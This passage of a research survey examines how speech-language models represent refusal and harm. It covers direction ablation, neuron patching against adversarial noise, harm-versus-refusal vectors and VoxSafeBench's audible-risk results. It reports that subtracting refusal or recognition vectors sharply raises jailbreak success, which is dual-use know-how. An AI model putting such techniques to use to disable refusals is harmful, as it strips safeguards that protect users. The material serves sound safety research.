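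Ablation may have produced no harmful answers in DeSTA2.5 partly because it sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which isn't necessarily its value for harmless prompts. If harmful prompts average 30 and harmless ones −10, for example, ablation moves the average harmful prompt only three quarters of the way to the harmless average. Han and colleagues found that ordinary ablation had only a weak effect in a DeSTA model, but replacing the component with the harmless average clearly increased attack success. DeSTA2.5's refusals could therefore depend on the refusal direction despite the 0% result.

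### Patching neurons instead of removing a direction

Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run. It doesn't require averaging over prompts or assuming that refusal depends on a single direction. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) used it to defend speech-language models against recordings with added noise designed to make them comply.

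The method first finds the neurons that the noise affects most. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$, it averages the absolute change in activation over the $L$ positions of the input:

$$\Delta A_i^l = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{n=1}^{L} \left| A_i^l(\text{noisy}, n) - A_i^l(\text{clean}, n) \right|$$

It then selects the neurons with the largest changes, between 0.1% and 20% of the total, and replaces their noisy activations with clean ones. The neurons can be in the audio encoder or the backbone's MLPs. In practice a defender wouldn't have the clean recording, so a denoising program has to approximate it.

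Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio gave safe answers to 20.5% of the attacked recordings. Patching raised this to up to 99%. The table below shows how the defences affected ordinary use.

| Defence in Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech | AirBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoising the recording | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.86% | 6.27% | 6.41 |
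| Patching 5% of backbone neurons | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |
| Patching 20% of backbone neurons | 3.66% | 6.69% | 6.83 |

Patching the backbone preserved conversation quality better than patching the encoder, but it slightly reduced transcription accuracy. Denoising alone also made 99.2% of answers safe, so the main advantage of patching is that it does less damage to ordinary use.

Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety with the original clean recordings and utility with denoised ones, so the two figures come from different versions of the method. Safety might be lower with the denoised recordings that a real defence would need. Their safety judge searched for particular phrases, so it could count nonsense as safe. For instance, adding a constant to a few encoder neurons scored well on safety but raised the word error rate to about 86%.

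SPIRIT shows that the model can refuse these spoken requests again when some of its activations are replaced with those from clean speech. Because the replacements also come from speech, the experiment doesn't test transfer between speech and text. To test that, researchers could run the model on the written version of a request, copy its activations at the closing template tokens, which both versions share, and insert them while the model processes the spoken version. If refusal depends on the same activations in both cases, patches from harmful text should make the model refuse harmful speech it would otherwise answer, and patches from harmless text should make it stop refusing. Researchers would also need to try patches from other harmful requests to check whether the effect depends on the particular request or only on the model's readiness to refuse.

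## Whether the shared direction tracks harm, refusal or the words spoken

A text vector that controls how Qwen2.5-Omni responds to speech may represent something narrower than safety in general. It may track harmful content, whatever makes the request harmful. It may track only whether the model is about to refuse, for whatever reason. Or it may track features of an internal transcript, and work on speech only because the backbone recovers the words.

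In ordinary test prompts all three go together. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful clip in the behavioural test by Foo and Lee, and the harm was always in the words, so those clips can't separate the three readings. Less typical requests can:

| What the direction marks | Harmful request that the model answers | Harmless request that the model refuses | Harmless words made risky by the speaker's voice |
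|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | High | Low | High, if the model recognises the risk |
| The coming refusal | Low | High | High only if the model refuses |
| Features of the transcript | High if the words sound harmful | High if the words sound harmful | No higher than for any other voice |

A direction that responds only to the words spoken could still track either harm or refusal, because a model could detect harm, or refuse, based on the words alone. Whether the direction follows harm or refusal is therefore a separate question from whether it responds to anything beyond the words.

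### Separating harm from refusal in text models

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models refused harmful requests less often when the chat-template tokens after the request were deleted. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, Llama-2-7B's from 100% to 85.3%, and Qwen2-7B's from 98.0% to 81.3%. This suggested that refusal is determined only after the request has ended, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

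At each position they computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, these harmful requests were mostly closer to the refused harmful average, and the harmless ones to the accepted harmless average. At the end of the template the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse. So the activations seem to reflect harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

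This gives two difference-in-means vectors:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}^{\,\text{request end}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{request end}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \bar{h}^{\,\text{template end}}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{template end}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

The vectors' average cosine similarity in Llama-2 was only about 0.1. But this doesn't establish that they represent two concepts, because they come from different positions, and a model could represent one concept along different directions at different positions.

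Ordinary steering doesn't always distinguish harm from refusal either. Adding the harm vector to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal vector made it refuse 100%. A researcher who only counted refusals in Llama-3 could easily mistake one vector for the other. The harm vector was much less effective in the other two models.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which more perceived harm should produce less refusal-like output. They described a user's request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For harmless requests, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harm vector flipped many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm vector produced "No", but subtracting the refusal vector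 did not. If the refusal vector mainly represented harm, subtracting it should have made harmful requests look harmless.

The researchers added the harm vector only to the request tokens, which come before the question. They added the refusal vector to all tokens, because adding it to the request tokens alone had almost no effect. The refusal vector could therefore act directly on the answer and hide any change it made to the model's judgment of harm. The result shows that the two vectors have different effects, but not that the refusal vector leaves that judgment unchanged.

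The harm vectors also varied more between types of harm than the refusal vectors did. In Qwen2, the harm vector for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal vectors. Subtracting the harm vector for the matching category made the model call every test request in that category harmless. Subtracting the vector for political campaigning did so for only 32% of the requests, and subtracting the average of the vectors for all categories did so for 52%.

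Foo and Lee's direction had a large effect on harm categories that they had left out of the fit. If speech models represent harm and refusal separately, as text models do, a fairly uniform refusal direction explains this result more easily than a harm direction that varies by category.

### A second separation, made by switching off attention heads

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated the two by intervening on the model. They first identified the attention heads most responsible for refusal, then ran harmful and benign prompts with these heads switched on and off. With the heads off, the model can't refuse in its usual way, so the remaining difference between harmful and benign prompts should reflect recognition. What the heads add for harmful prompts, minus what they add for benign ones, should reflect refusal:

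$$v_H \approx \bar{h}^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}^{\text{off}}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_R \approx \big(\bar{h}^{\text{on}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}^{\text{off}}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \big(\bar{h}^{\text{on}}_{\text{benign}} - \bar{h}^{\text{off}}_{\text{benign}}\big)$$

(They trained linear classifiers to find these directions, so the formulas are approximate.)

The cosine between $v_R$ and $v_H$ was about −0.9 in early layers and approached that of random vectors in deep ones. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reflex that later dissolves, but the early value may be partly an artefact. If $c$ is the difference between harmful and benign prompts with the heads on, rearranging the second formula gives $v_R \approx c - v_H$, so $v_H$ enters the refusal vector with a minus sign. Even if $c$ and $v_H$ were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $v_R$ and $v_H$ would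 be −0.71. The near-zero value in deep layers is more informative. It requires the component of $c$ along $v_H$ to be about as long as $v_H$ itself, as we'd expect if the heads add refusal without changing recognition.

The researchers tested the recognition vector by using it to steer models on 100 prompts that could be read as harmless or sinister, such as a question about silencing someone. They tested the refusal vector by adding it while models processed harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

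| Model | Ambiguous prompts interpreted as harmful, before → after adding recognition vector | Share of those harmful interpretations that led to refusal | Harmless Alpaca requests refused, before → after adding refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% → 42% | 9.5% | 0% → 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 74% | 93.2% | 0% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% → 96% | 93.8% | 0% → 18% |

Llama's results fit the idea of two separate directions well. The recognition vector changed how the model interpreted the prompts but rarely made it refuse, while the refusal vector made it refuse almost everything.

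Qwen doesn't fit nearly as well. The recognition vector made it refuse about 90% of the ambiguous prompts, while the refusal vector made it refuse only 18% of the Alpaca requests. Ambiguous prompts are probably easier to push towards refusal, but the supposed refusal vector was clearly not the only way to produce refusals. Subtracting the vectors also gave mixed results. On JailbreakBench, Qwen's attack success rate rose from 18% to 94% without the recognition vector and to 76% without the refusal vector. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, the rate was 44% without the recognition vector and 94% without the refusal vector.

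In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues switched off the refusal heads and amplified the recognition vector up to twentyfold. The text became more toxic and the refusal rate stayed at zero. They had chosen those heads because refusal depends on them, so the zero refusal rate was close to guaranteed and is weak evidence that recognition and refusal are completely independent.

There is good evidence that text models can represent harm and refusal differently. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions and trains models to couple them. How separately the two operate seems to vary by model. Most of the causal evidence on speech comes from Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone belongs to the model family in which Wu and colleagues found that recognizing harm was most likely to trigger refusal.

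### Repeating the separation with speech

No published study appears to have separated harm from refusal for spoken requests. Wu and colleagues limit their analysis to text, and Foo and Lee mention the distinction only to explain why they call their direction refusal-linked.

The vectors that transfer more likely represent refusal than harm. Foo and Lee fitted their directions at the last position of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal but not harm. SARSteer's vector, which comes from appending a written refusal, worked even when Lin and colleagues computed it from harmless recordings. But all these studies measured refusals or harmful answers, and a harm vector could affect both, particularly in a Qwen model, so the vectors could still represent harm.

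Zhao and colleagues' question about harm would also work with speech. Researchers could play a request, add the harm vector from written requests at the audio positions, and ask in writing whether the request could cause harm. If adding the vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", the vector would carry a judgment of harm from text to speech. The same question would test whether fine-tuned speech-language models still classify requests as harmful when they no longer refuse them.

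Computing a harm vector is harder from speech than from text, because speech has no exact counterpart to the last token of the request. The last audio vector may cover only silence or the end of a consonant. The first text token after the audio might be a better choice, but it is part of the template, so it could contain some of the refusal signal. Researchers would have to try several positions and repeat the comparison with misbehaving cases at each one.

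### Why most of the evidence comes from prompts read aloud

Even if the direction marks harm, it might mark only harm expressed in the words. Nearly all the speech experiments use synthesised speech made from written requests in text benchmarks. In *SpeechJBB*, for instance, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) translated JailbreakBench into four languages, created mixed-language versions, and synthesised all of it.

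Speech tests built from text benchmarks can reuse their harm categories and tested scoring methods. Reading a prompt aloud gives a spoken and a written version with the same words, so a difference in the model's behaviour can't come from the content. A speech synthesiser can also keep the voice constant across a thousand clips, or change only the accent.

Human recordings are much harder to get. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) asked 52 researchers to record harmful and stereotyped statements in five languages. Only half of the participants agreed to a public release, which cut the dataset from 6,118 entries to 3,414. Some worried that others would hear their voice out of context and associate them with what they had read aloud. The statements came from text benchmarks, so the harm is still in the words even though the voices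 are human.

Matching the words across modalities helps when comparing them, but it seriously limits what a test can show about what a shared direction represents. A backbone that used only its own transcript would pass every such test, even with the paraphrased prompts that Foo and Lee tried.

An accurate internal transcript wouldn't guarantee refusal. Ceccatelli and colleagues found that several models with strong speech recognition and spoken reasoning were among the easiest to jailbreak.

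### Risks in the words and risks in the voice

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the words are harmless and the risk is only audible. It has 22 tasks in English and Chinese on safety, fairness and privacy, divided into two tiers. In Tier 1 the risk is in the words, and each item comes as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. Tier 2 covers the audible risks and is audio only. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, a person with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away, or an adult asks about violent films while a child is audible in the background. A text model and a human reviewer checked that each Tier 2 transcript was harmless by itself.

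Refusal in Tier 1 mostly carried over to speech. Without jailbreak prompts, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% as English text and 92.1% as clean speech. Other safeguards carried over less reliably. When requests contained credentials such as account numbers, Gemini-3-Pro leaked them in 23.9% of cases from text and 77.7% from clean speech. The words were the same, so its handling of speech can't be equivalent to reading a transcript. Qwen3-Omni leaked credentials about equally often from text (72.6%) and speech (69.5%).

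In Tier 2, the right response may be to refuse, to warn the user and then answer, or to tell a child to get an adult. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore report a safety awareness rate, the share of answers that mention the cue and either warn or decline. Every model received a written reminder that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter.

They then asked the models about the cue directly, for example whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult. The table gives the share of clips in which each model identified the cue, followed by its safety awareness rate on the same audio.

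| Model | Child speaking | Slurred speech | Child in background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1% / 39.5% | 92.5% / 76.1% | 84.5% / 42.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% / 0.0% | 92.8% / 2.7% | 39.1% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% / 0.5% | 61.2% / 12.6% | 91.5% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 92.0% / 18.5% | 81.6% / 25.9% | 96.0% / 49.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% / 0.3% | 72.4% / 1.4% | 43.0% / 1.5% |

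Qwen3-Omni identified the speaker as a child in 90% of cases, but only 0.5% of its answers reflected this. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this a speech grounding gap.

Kimi-Audio scored 1.3% on a two-option question where guessing would give about 50%, probably because it answered "adult" nearly every time. The test clips therefore seem to contain only children's voices. A model that answered "child" nearly every time would score very high on them, so the 90% detection figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on adult voices.

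Stating the cue in writing gives better evidence that the models have often learned how to respond. When the transcript identified the speaker as a child, the safety awareness rate rose from 39.5% to 85.0% for Gemini-3-Pro and from 18.5% to 58.0% for the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni. For anger, the two models reached only 32% and 22% even with the cue in writing, so they often don't seem to have learned to calm an angry speaker before discussing a knife.

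Synthetic speech doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures. Three adults recorded the scripts for anger, a child in the background, and unsafe background sounds. With their recordings, average safety awareness was two to three percentage points higher than with synthetic speech, a small difference compared with the gap between heard and written cues. The human recordings did not cover the tests of children's voices or slurred speech.

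### What these failures imply about the shared direction

These results fit the transcript reading. The models refuse when the words are harmful, and mostly respond as usual when only the voice or the scene signals a risk. But Wang, Liu and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so the failures don't show whether a safety subspace exists for audible risks or whether it overlaps with the one for text.

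At least three internal explanations would produce the same answers. The cue in the child's voice may not affect the direction that represents harm. The model may represent the harm but not refuse, as Llama did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Or the model may classify a child with a power drill as a case for friendly advice rather than as harmful. To adapt its answer to a child, the model must identify the child's voice, classify the request as risky for that speaker, and then change its answer. Asking the model whether answering could cause harm would test the second step, which the question about the speaker's age does not cover.

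A model that tells a child to fetch an adult hasn't necessarily refused, so its activations might barely shift along a refusal direction even when it responds correctly. A harm direction is more relevant here, but nobody seems to have measured one in speech.

### An experiment with identical words

To test whether the shared direction tracks the words spoken, researchers would need to keep the words fixed while changing the risk. They would record each request in a voice that makes it riskier, such as a child's, and in a neutral voice, such as an adult's. They would then fit a harm direction and a refusal direction on written requests and measure how far each recording lies along both.

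A simple comparison of the two voices wouldn't be enough, because a child's voice might shift every activation along the text direction for reasons unrelated to safety. A second set of requests that are equally safe for everyone controls for this. If $p$ is the average component along a unit direction $r$, the quantity of interest is

$$I = \big(p_{\text{drill, child}} - p_{\text{drill, adult}}\big) - \big(p_{\text{capital, child}} - p_{\text{capital, adult}}\big)$$

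where "drill" stands for requests that are risky for a child and "capital" for questions such as the capital of France. Suppose the drill requests average 6 for children and 2 for adults, and the others 3 and 2. Then $I = 4 - 1 = 3$, and the direction responds to the combination of request and speaker. If both sets rose by 4, $I$ would be zero and the direction would only reflect the voice.

Under the transcript reading, $I$ should be close to zero along both directions. If the harm direction is general, $I$ should be positive along it, even for requests the model answers normally. Along the refusal direction, $I$ should be positive mainly where the model declines. Repeating the measurement with the cue in writing would show how large $I$ is when the model certainly has the information.

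*AOR-Bench* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the words sound harmful but background audio reveals a legitimate situation. If a direction tracks only the words, the projection onto it should stay high whatever the background.

The next step is to ablate the text directions while the model processes audio. This requires a model that sometimes gets Tier 2 right, because there must be a safe response to remove. That rules out the standard version of Qwen3-Omni, but the thinking version responded appropriately to 49.3% of the clips with a child in the background, and its weights are public. However, it reasons in writing before it answers. If it writes that a child is present, the cue is now in text, and a text direction could act on it from then on. Researchers would therefore have to ablate the direction in separate runs, one during the prompt and one during the written reasoning.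 They would also need to judge full answers, since a warning can start with the same word as ordinary advice.

Human recordings should be easier to collect for this experiment than for ordinary safety tests, because nobody has to read anything harmful aloud. One adult can read the same sentence calmly, angrily and with slurred speech, which keeps the speaker constant. Testing children's voices would require several children and several adults, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's voice. The children's parents would also have to consent. If ablating the text direction removed warnings as often for audible cues as for written ones, and ablating random directions had little effect, the text direction would capture more than the words spoken. If it removed warnings only for written cues, the model would have to be handling audible risks in some other way.
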